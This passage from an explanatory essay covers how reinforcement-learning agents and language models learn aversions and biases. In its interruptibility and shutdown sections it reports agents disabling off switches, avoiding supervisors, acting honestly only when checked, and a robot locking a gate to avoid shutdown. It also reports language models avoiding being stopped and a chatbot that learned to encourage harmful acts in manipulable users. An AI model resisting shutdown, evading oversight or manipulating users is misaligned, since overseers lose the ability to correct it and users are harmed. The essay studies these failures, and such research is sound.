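| 8 | No | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only the agents with memory relied less on colour by the last race. The lowest score, 4.6, is within the range for a single random player, though an average over many random players would be much closer to 0. It is also far from −28, the weakest score expected from an agent that chose purely by conduct.

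Agents trained in unbiased communities scored slightly below 0 in the last race, while those from highly biased communities always scored above 0, and the most extreme came near the theoretical maximum. In between, the index rose roughly in proportion to the bias. This surprised the researchers, because an agent that goes by colour should always choose the better colour, even if it is only slightly better. They suggest that the agents were hedging, since the five bots in an episode often don't reflect the community they came from.

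### Why the agents kept judging by colour

The paper gives formulas for the reward each of four strategies would earn over k races. R is the reward for rowing with a cooperator, S is the reward for rowing with a defector, and ρ is the chance that a partner picked by colour cooperates.

- Pick by colour and never reconsider: k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S)
- Pick by colour, but replace a partner who defects: kR − [(1 − ρ)/ρ][1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ](R − S)
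- Pick the first partner by colour, watch everyone, and pick only cooperators from then on: (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S
- Know from the start who cooperates: kR

With two races, R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5, these come to 3, 3.75, 4.5 and 6. The second figure, 3.75, is the average of two equally likely cases. If the first partner cooperates, it stays for both races, which brings 6. If it doesn't, the first race brings 0 and the replacement has an even chance of bringing 3 in the second, for an average of 1.5.

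With eight races, the four strategies earn 12, 21.0, 22.5 and 24. Attending to conduct helps much more when agents have time to use what they learn from it, which fits the lower indices of agents trained on eight races.

These figures apply when colour predicts nothing, as in the tests. In a biased training community, an agent can earn most of the available reward by choosing partners by colour. If 90 per cent of teal partners cooperate, an agent that always picks teal and never reconsiders earns 21.6 over eight races, and one that watches everyone earns 23.7. Learning to judge by conduct then adds 2.1, compared with 10.5 when colour predicts nothing. An agent that has learned about colour therefore gains little from learning the harder skill.

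It is also a much harder skill. Purple means the same thing throughout training, so the network can store that meaning in its weights, whereas a badge means something new in every episode. The agent has to see who rows well, link that to a few pixels and remember it until the next race. The badge is also less noticeable than the colour.

The agents with memory could still have judged partners by their conduct. In eight races, they could have tried all five other players and used what they had learned in the remaining three. Yet Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that all their agents behaved more like the strategy that never reconsiders than like the one that replaces a bad partner. The agents were able to get the partners they wanted, since those from extreme communities sorted themselves by colour very effectively. They also had no favourite boats or seats that might explain the pattern.

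The tests measured only the preference agents had at the end of training, so they don't show how long it would last if training continued in a balanced community.

The bots' conduct was fixed, so the agents' preferences couldn't change it, but in real groups they might. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) trained agents in a world where they collect resources and have to coordinate with a buyer to sell them. Agents whose skills didn't match their group's stereotype often failed to make a sale if they kept offering what they were good at collecting. The stereotyped behaviour could persist after the original difference between the groups disappeared. Accurate, up-to-date information wouldn't end statistical discrimination in such a world, because the groups really would behave differently.

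### Stereotypes without a difference between groups

A learner can also come to disfavour a group that is no worse than the others. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, simulated a learner that repeatedly asks a member of one of four groups for help. Members of every group help 90 per cent of the time. The learner starts with a Beta(1,1) belief about each group, so it initially estimates a 50 per cent chance of help from each.

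The agent chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method with good theoretical guarantees. Each time, it draws a random value from its belief about each group and asks the group with the highest draw. Its probability of choosing a group therefore equals the probability it assigns to that group being the best.

The learner starts with a 25 per cent chance of picking each group. If its first request succeeds, its estimate for that group rises to 0.67, and its chance of picking that group again rises to 40 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. The chance of picking the same group reaches 67 per cent after five successes in a row and 79 per cent after ten. In 50 simulations of 40 rounds each, the learner typically concentrated on one group and underrated the others. The group it favoured depended on chance results in the first few rounds. A learner that chose at random rated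 all four groups more accurately.

Unlike the hot stove effect, this process doesn't require a bad experience. The neglected groups look worse because the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5, which is too low, and stops collecting evidence that would raise it. An innate prior matters here even though it treats all groups alike. If members of every group helped only 10 per cent of the time, the same estimate would be too high, and the untried groups would look more attractive than the one the learner had tried.

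The false belief also never reduces the learner's reward, so training on reward alone can't penalise it. All four groups are equally good, and the learner receives as much help by staying with one as by spreading its requests.

Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people, who visited a fictional city and chose helpers from four invented groups, earning a cent for each success. In the first experiment, participants who chose for themselves went to their favourite group about 22 times in 40 rounds and to their least favourite about five times. They guessed that the favourite would help 86 times in 100 and the least favourite 42 times, a gap of 44 points. The gap was 17 points among people who met every group equally often. They serve as the baseline because ranking anyone's guesses from best to worst produces some gap.

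The second experiment was much larger and found a smaller effect, with gaps of 32 and 22 points. It also included people who made no choices and only saw an earlier participant's choices and outcomes. Their gap was 35 points, so the effect can occur in people who don't make the choices themselves. Artificial agents, too, often learn from another agent's records (off-policy learning). If those records contain very little about some group, the new agent may neglect that group as well.

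### Language models in the same position

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* extended the theory to explain why people's stereotypes have more than one dimension. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game from the same line of research. A model fills 40 vacancies, each time choosing among applicants from four invented groups. The jobs fall into four types, with doctors in one and janitors in another. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and the model learns the outcome of each hire.

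The main measure, a stratification index, is 0 if a model spreads each group evenly over the four types of job and 2 if it confines each group to a single type. Fair random hiring scores about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, the newest models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted groups by job type more strongly than their predecessors did, although such models usually do better on ordinary bias tests. They probably sort more strongly because they draw firmer conclusions from earlier outcomes.

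Who got which job varied between runs about as much as between people. That suggests the models were reacting to early luck, not repeating a prejudice from their training text. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, its assignments were much more consistent between runs, so the groups' names or order of appearance may have contributed.

Wu and colleagues also cut the chance of success to 10 per cent. The models then sorted applicants less, as the theory predicts, though most still sorted them more than random hiring would.

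In another of their experiments, models placed refugees from four ethnic groups in Canadian cities, and some versions added randomly assigned personal details. Adding age and education reduced ethnic stratification by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. The models evidently had priors about which traits matter. But the experiment measured sorting by ethnicity, so some of the unfairness may have moved to age or education rather than disappeared.

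In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025), language-model agents worked together on tasks at which each had the same 80 per cent chance of success. They still came to see particular colleagues as suited to particular roles, and more so when another model assigned the work. The agents were identified only by number and belonged to no groups, so the study shows how models form mistaken impressions of individuals, but not that those impressions spread to a class.

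In the hiring experiments, unlike the boat race, the models' weights never change during the game. A model learns from the record of earlier rounds in its conversation, so a stereotype formed this way should disappear when that record is removed. The stereotype could last much longer in an agent that keeps its history from one job to the next.

### When the shortcut becomes the goal

The boat race resembles a wider problem that researchers named goal misgeneralisation in 2022. An agent with this problem remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. The agent that ran to the right instead of going for the coin is an early example. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left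 corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner.

A theorem shows that an agent can pass training with the wrong goal when situations that separate it from the intended goal are rare. Suppose total reward always lies between 0 and 1, and avoiding purple partners differs from avoiding unreliable ones in only one training situation in 100. An agent that gets every such situation wrong loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes if training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average. The theorem shows only that such an agent can pass. Whether training produces one depends on the inductive biases that made colour easier to learn than conduct.

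The rarity of exceptions can't fully explain the boat race results. In a community where eight of the ten purple bots cooperate and eight of the ten teal ones defect, four bots are exceptions. With five bots drawn at random, 72 per cent of episodes include at least one exception. Agents from communities like this one met exceptions often, yet the index rose steadily with bias, which suggests that they still relied on colour.

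Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem in principle. Under this objective, an adversary chooses the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, so it would keep supplying reliable purple partners until the agent stopped passing them over. In simulated mazes, agents trained with practical versions of this method misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly generated mazes, though the method didn't always succeed. It requires a simulator that can produce the exceptions and a reward that is still correct in them.

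Goal misgeneralisation would be more serious than a habit of walking towards teal partners. An agent with only the habit might treat everyone alike in a job that involved no walking, but an agent whose goal was to keep away from purple partners could find new ways to do so, such as ignoring their messages or giving them different shifts. We can't tell from the boat race which of these the agents learned, because the researchers tested them on the same river where they had trained.

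## What agents learn from people who interrupt or stop them

An agent can lose all the reward from a task when a person switches it off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outdoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. Going out is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in.

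The designers gave fetching a higher reward because they wanted the robot to do it, and the person stopped the robot only to keep it dry. Because of the hot stove effect, the robot might keep staying inside even after the company put a roof over the yard.

### Avoiding a place, an event or a person

The robot's observations determine what it learns to avoid. If it can sense neither the weather nor the person, it can attach the low value only to being outdoors, so it avoids that place even in dry weather. A robot with a rain sensor learns that going out is worth 1 in dry weather and 0 in rain. It goes out when it's dry, so it is avoiding an event, the shutdown that comes with rain, rather than a place.

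Now suppose the robot has no rain sensor but can see whether the operator is in the yard, and the operator works every other day. On working days, going out is worth 0.5. On the operator's days off, nobody shuts the robot down, and it fetches boxes through the rain for the full reward of 1, because its reward ignores water damage. It learns to go out only when the operator is away. This is an instrumental aversion to a person. It could become a class aversion if the robot's network associated the low value with something other people share with the operator, such as an orange jacket.

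An agent can also avoid an interruption without staying away from the operator. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) lists disabling the switch, blocking the operator from using it and disabling the operator as actions that would let an agent continue for longer. The last two would obstruct or harm a person, though the agent might only be seeking the reward it would otherwise lose.

### Safe interruptibility

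Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their first step was to stop treating interruptions as part of the world. In their set-up, pressing the button makes the agent's own program switch to a substitute policy, such as "stop moving". The probability that the agent takes a given action is then

θI × (its probability under the substitute policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

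I is the designers' rule for when an interruption should begin, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys it. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and any substitute policy followed during interruptions, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy becomes optimal for a world without interruptions. This means that, in the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, the gap between what its own policy would earn with no further interruptions and the most that any policy could earn must shrink to zero over time.

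Q-learning meets this definition. For the warehouse robot, suppose the yard offers two actions, carrying a box (worth 1) and shutting down (worth 0), and an interruption imposes the second. The proof, in outline, goes as follows:

1. An interruption changes which action the robot takes, but not what that action brings. Shutting down brings 0 whoever chose it.
2. Q-learning updates the value of the action the robot actually took, so a shutdown in the rain doesn't lower the value of carrying a box.
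3. When it updates the value of going outside, it uses the best action available in the yard, whatever the robot does there. Leaving discounting aside, that gives 1.
4. Interruptions therefore affect how often each value changes, but not the figure it moves towards.
5. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, all its values approach the correct ones. Since 1 is more than 0.6, it goes outside.

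The last step is the most demanding because the robot must sometimes ignore the button. If every trip outside ended in a shutdown, it would never learn what reward carrying a box brings. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, on the nth visit to a state the agent explores with probability 1/√n and ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n. On the hundredth visit each probability is 10 per cent, so even if people try to interrupt the agent every time, it has a 1 per cent chance of making a random move of its own. In general that chance is 1/n, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. But the sum grows so slowly that after 10,000 visits the agent has made only about ten such moves on average.

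Sarsa, the standard on-policy method, fails the definition because in the third step it uses the action the agent actually takes next. In the yard, that action is carrying half the time and shutting down the other half, so going outside is worth 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa fails using a similar small environment. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between two. In the second state, people force it at least half the time into an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving would be worth 2 without interruptions, but is worth at most 1.75 with them. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

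Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change: during an interruption, it updates its values using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action. If the robot's own policy in the yard carries a box 95 per cent of the time and shuts down at random the other 5 per cent, the value of going outside is 0.95. This value approaches 1 as the robot explores less.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem as Sarsa because interruptions lower the reward used in their updates. If the robot usually gets a reward of 0.6, a dry trip that brings 1 gives a multiplier of +0.4, and a rainy trip that brings 0 gives −0.6. The average is −0.1, so training gradually makes the robot less likely to go out. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods have an easy fix.

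### Why deleting interrupted episodes can backfire

A designer might prefer to delete every episode in which somebody intervened. This would work in the warehouse because the rain has nothing to do with how well the robot was doing. Only dry trips would remain in the data, so the robot would correctly value going out at 1.

People often intervene because something is going wrong, and deleting the interrupted experience then creates a new bias. Orseau and Armstrong point to an example that can be pictured as a robot choosing between a corridor and a ramp. The corridor always brings a reward of 1/2. The ramp brings 2/3 half the time and nothing the other half, when the robot tips over. The ramp is therefore worth 1/3 on average, so the robot should use the corridor.

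Suppose a person catches the robot whenever it starts to tip, and the designers delete those trips from the data. Every remaining ramp trip brought 2/3, so the ramp now looks better than the corridor. The robot learns to take the ramp every time, even though this makes people intervene on half its trips. The ramp still looks better if the person misses some falls, as long as they catch more than two-thirds of them.

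Reweighting the data to correct for the interruptions doesn't always work either. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that a method that learns from the total reward of whole episodes can settle on wrong values, even if the agent generates every possible episode infinitely often. The method does find the right values under certain conditions.

### The off switch in a gridworld

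*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on neural networks. The agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. The direct path goes through a corridor with a tile that holds the agent in place half the time, until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere in the grid, but this makes its path longer. If the direct path took 10 steps and the detour 14, disabling the interruption would raise the agent's average score from −30 to 36.

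The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted only uninterrupted episodes. Pressing the button does not raise this score and the extra steps lower it, so the agent that scores best ignores the button.

Two algorithms were trained for a million steps each, with 20 runs per algorithm, and the worst quarter of the runs were dropped. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. The button made a difference of only 4 points in the plotted scores, so a developer who looked only at scores could easily have missed that A2C was pressing it.

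Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on two changes to its code. The team had the agent learn from the action the interruption imposed, not the one it had proposed. Otherwise it would have learned that moving left from that tile often fails, and would again have treated the interruption as part of its environment. The team also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up several steps of actual reward before estimating the rest, because that feature makes the method partly on-policy.

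In an informal experiment, Richard Möhn tried interruptions that ended the episode instead of imposing an action. His agents balanced a pole on a cart, and he interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. Compared with uninterrupted training, the cart's average position shifted left from −0.06 to −0.12 under a version of Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning. Möhn wasn't sure the figures were stable enough to support a conclusion. If the shift is real, Q-learning offers little protection when interruptions don't take the form the proof assumes.

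Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an agent's response to interruptions depends on whether the values or scores it learns from include the effects of imposed actions, not on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. For example, Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but still ignores interruptions. They compared four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on an easier version of another grid from the 2017 set, in which an agent that drinks whisky gets a small reward but then moves mostly at random.

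| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try out variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most. As the table shows, an algorithm that ignores imposed actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the random moves that follow the whisky, so it fails to protect itself. An algorithm can handle both cases correctly only if the designer decides in advance which disturbances count as part of the world.

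Langlois and Everitt also ran an experiment in which agents could avoid a supervisor. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either case it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the agent receives 0 for honesty and 1 for exploiting the flaw, while in reality it receives 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

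Q-learning and Safe Sarsa kept trying to exploit a flaw in the real task's reward, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Sarsa retreated to the simulation, although honest work in the real task would have earned more reward. This comes close to an aversion to supervision, since the agent gave up reward to stay where the supervisor wouldn't intervene. Evolution strategies produced an agent that was honest in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. All 100 training runs gave the same results. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Safe Sarsa arguably preferable to the more successful but deceptive agent, because their failures make the flaw obvious.

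### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions that happen to somebody else. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars gain reward for arriving quickly and lose some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate despite the small penalty, and Adam can't brake when snow makes it necessary.

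Bob never interrupted his own car, but the car still learned from what Adam did. It avoided the interruption by moving closer to the person responsible, so measuring how far agents keep from people would not reveal this aversion.

The 2016 definition doesn't apply to such cases, because the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two requirements: the agents must keep trying every action in every state, and, given the state, the action and the agents' current values, the next update must not depend on how likely people are to interrupt. Q-learners that can see everyone's actions meet both requirements if they explore enough.

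Interrupting one Q-learner can change what another learns if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and chooses 0 only 5 per cent of the time, while exploring, so the first agent is rewarded for choosing 0 only 5 per cent of the time. If people override the second agent nine times in ten and make it choose 1, the first agent's chance of a reward for choosing 0 drops to 0.5 per cent. The first agent cannot tell that anyone intervened, so it lowers its estimate of the value of choosing 0.

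The solution is to tell every agent when anyone interrupts one of them, and to discard those steps. Discarding them causes no bias because the decision to interrupt depends here on the state and the action, whereas the person on the ramp stepped in because of how things were turning out. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that there is no bias for agents that keep tables of values. They left neural networks to later work, and warned that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

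### What the guarantee leaves out

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Developers generally train today's language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C, and the proofs for Q-learning don't cover them. Whether such agents learn to avoid interruptions depends on whether people interrupt them during training. If an automatic check scores each task and nobody intervenes, there are no interruptions to learn from. But if people stop some of the runs and those runs score badly, the agent can learn to avoid being stopped, as in the example of the rainy trips.

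Even for Q-learning, the assumptions rarely hold in practice. The proof requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break itself beyond repair. It also requires that the agent never stop exploring and that the button sometimes fail. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. On the schedule they use, this agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps.

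The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, but many agents have to rely on memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying through traffic with patchy sensor data while a supervisor occasionally took over the steering. After the drone regained control, it was more likely to collide, and its memory held less usable information about the task. The best of three networks redesigned to account for interruptions reduced these collisions by 74 per cent. The drone had no aversion to its supervisor, so bad behaviour after an interruption is weak evidence of aversion. Language models can also mishandle interruptions without being averse to the user. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of six models working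 as web agents, reports that they often keep acting on outdated assumptions after a user changes a request.

Another objection is that an interruption often carries information. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. In practice, people may stop an agent because its reward function is wrong. An agent that disregards interruptions will then try the same thing again, as Q-learning did with the flawed task.

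The most serious objection is that the guarantee covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, while an agent that plans and understands what an off switch does may act to prevent its use without ever having experienced it. Suppose the warehouse robot can predict that people will shut it down in the rain, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from going out. If locking the gate behind it would keep the operator away and reduce its reward by only 0.1 through lost time, it expects 0.9, so it locks the gate. The idealised agent of 2016 also plans, but it has no such incentive because it wrongly assumes that it will always follow its own policy. A robot that correctly predicts its own shutdowns doesn't make this assumption.

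*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this worry precise. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it tampers with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural responses reject this assumption. He also argues that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, which can outweigh staying switched on. Both points seem right, but they describe agents that somebody has managed to give suitable goals, and the warehouse robot's reward includes no such goals.

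In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading language models sometimes avoided being stopped. The rate varied greatly with the model and its instructions. Thorstad considers the evidence too narrow to support broad conclusions about future systems.

One response is to depend less on what the agent has learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with. This would keep the warehouse robot from disabling its switch, but the robot could still stay indoors, where nobody has a reason to press the switch.

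## Aversions that enter through a learned reward

The designers of the warehouse robot wrote its reward by hand, and nothing in it concerned people. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot reply, so developers train a reward model on human judgements and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model scores a group unfairly, an agent can learn every value correctly and still disfavour that group, because doing so earns more reward.

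### From comparisons to a reward

To train a reward model, developers show people, called raters, two replies to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a score r and turns the difference into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Training reduces −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), as given in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025). For this pair, that quantity is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B, so unexpected choices change the scores most. Over many similar comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted share of choices matches the actual share.

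A small bias in the ratings therefore becomes a small difference in reward. Suppose a chatbot can answer warmly or curtly, and both answers are equally useful. Raters split evenly between the two for most users, but choose the curt answer 55 per cent of the time when the user writes in a certain dialect. For those users, the curt answer scores ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 more than the warm one. One rater in ten can produce this gap by always picking the curt answer for dialect speakers, if the other nine have no preference.

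Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that this training approximates:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

The number β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original chatbot. If the chatbot was originally curt half the time, it becomes curt with dialect speakers 55 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 10 and 98 per cent at β = 20. It stays curt with everyone else half the time.

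One rater in ten can have this much influence only because the others have no preference. If the other nine picked the warm answer 80 per cent of the time, it would win 72 per cent of all comparisons, and optimisation would amplify warmth instead. A minority's bias is most likely to affect the learned reward in details that most raters don't care about.

Real replies differ in many ways at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Shapira and colleagues that accounts for this in studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users. To a first approximation, training makes a trait more common if, among the replies the model already gives, those with the trait score higher on average. If warm replies also tended to be more accurate, their accuracy could cancel a slight bias against warmth. However, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*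 (2026), most evidence that this kind of training strengthens sycophancy is observational, and it often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation method.

### Raters' own aversions

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores depend on who seems to be speaking. They trained reward models on public sets of comparisons, including one from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where the comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. They then put "I am a woman" before one copy of an answer and "I am a man" before another. An unbiased model should score each copy higher about half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 scored the woman's copy higher 90 per cent of the time, and it scored "I am black" above "I am white" 79 per cent of the time.

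The labels also affected the model's judgement of quality. Without labels, it picked the better of two answers 79 per cent of the time. This fell to 70 per cent when the better answer was labelled as a man's and the worse one as a woman's, and rose to 85 per cent when the labels were reversed.

In this case, the bias worked against men and white people. Reward models built on seven different base models all showed biases by gender and race, so Kumar and colleagues attribute them to the comparison data. This is reasonable, but the base models were all trained on a great deal of human text and could have acquired the same bias from it. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models penalised African American Language, which is closer to the dialect example.

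Kumar and colleagues' results show that a class label alone can change the reward. They didn't measure the attitudes of the people who voted, so the claim that a rater's dislike leads to a biased reward is an inference from how the training works.

### What the reward model inherits

Reward models usually start as pretrained language models and keep some of those models' leanings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and learned from the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

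In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues traced this difference to pretraining. They trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data, then compared how the models scored words about individual achievement and words about relationships. The Llama model favoured achievement, and the Gemma model favoured relationships. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even 100,000 didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen.

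A base model's bad associations with a group of people could persist in the same way, although these experiments didn't measure such attitudes. They might persist for longer, since few of the comparisons in a typical set would involve that group. The chatbot also starts from a pretrained model, so a bias can enter the formula twice, through the old probability and through r. Increasing β reduces the influence of the old probability but increases that of any bias in r.

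### Mistaking the reason for a choice

A comparison records which option a rater chose but not why. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) cites Tien and colleagues, who found that reward models often learn features that merely accompany the preferred option, and so fail in new situations.

This may explain the most troubling result in the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues. They compared their ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where users choose between two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the website's users and 6,591st on average across the models. The website's 12,515 users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but the gap is very large.

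Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible. Raters reject insults, and insults often name a group, so a reward model could learn to penalise the name. Another of their findings fits this explanation. "Jews" was among the short answers that one reward model scored lowest, both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. If the model had learned to rate Jews as bad, it should have given the word a high score as an answer to the second question. It seems to have penalised any mention of them. A chatbot trained on such a reward might avoid talking about a group, even with members of that group, although the raters only wanted to prevent abuse.

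The same mistake can occur when an agent infers a reward from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by assuming that people act to maximise some reward and looking for one that fits what they do. Suppose staff take a detour nine times in ten when a cleaner is in the corridor, because the floor is wet. Under the formula for comparisons, the detour must be worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than the direct route. A penalty of 2.2 for passing cleaners fits this behaviour, but so does a penalty of 2.2 for wet floors, or any split between the two. The agent can't tell which is right until it sees what staff do when a cleaner is on a dry floor.

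People's false beliefs can cause a worse error. Suppose managers choose teal porters over purple ones 75 per cent of the time because they wrongly believe that purple porters are less reliable. An agent that treats these choices as directly expressing what the managers want will infer that a teal porter is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more. The managers are practising statistical discrimination, but the agent has acquired a taste for teal porters and will keep choosing them even after it learns that both groups are equally reliable. To avoid this, the agent would need evidence about what the managers believe as well as what they choose. The error follows from the method's assumption that people choose what they think is best, but nobody has yet demonstrated the error in a trained agent.

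### When the social reward stops

An agent that learns from people's approval may later have to act without it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a learner on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. Each step forward gave a reward of −0.045, and a caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the learner reached a green square. An ordinary learner got steadily better at reaching the square until the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. Its performance then quickly dropped to zero. This made sense, because a four-step trip that had earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 now earned −0.18.

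Another learner also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the missing rewards, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. A learner that had practised with only one obstacle could use these predicted rewards to improve on grids with five.

The quality of the internal rewards depended on how well the network was trained. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty network scored highly.

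The same design could preserve an aversion. Suppose the caregiver had deducted 0.4 whenever the learner approached a stranger. After the caregiver left, an ordinary learner would lose this aversion once it had approached a few strangers without a penalty (extinction). A learner with the network would still receive the predicted penalty every time, because the network learns only from the caregiver and harmless meetings would never correct it. The learner would approach strangers only if doing so earned it more than 0.4 in other rewards.

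Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a lesson in helping. Their caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached a goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. They report that the learner internalised this lesson too. Nobody has run the version with strangers. A chatbot's reward model works in much the same way as the network, because it keeps supplying the raters' judgements after the raters have left.

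### Learning to treat some users differently

Some developers also train chatbots on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down. A chatbot usually has no information about the raters who judge it, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so it can learn what each kind of user rewards.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as addiction or violent urges. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good ratings only when the chatbot endorsed the harmful thing they wanted to do. In each round, the researchers trained the model to write more like it did in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like it did in the worst-rated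 sixteenth.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from notes in its memory about each user's character traits, such as being easily influenced.

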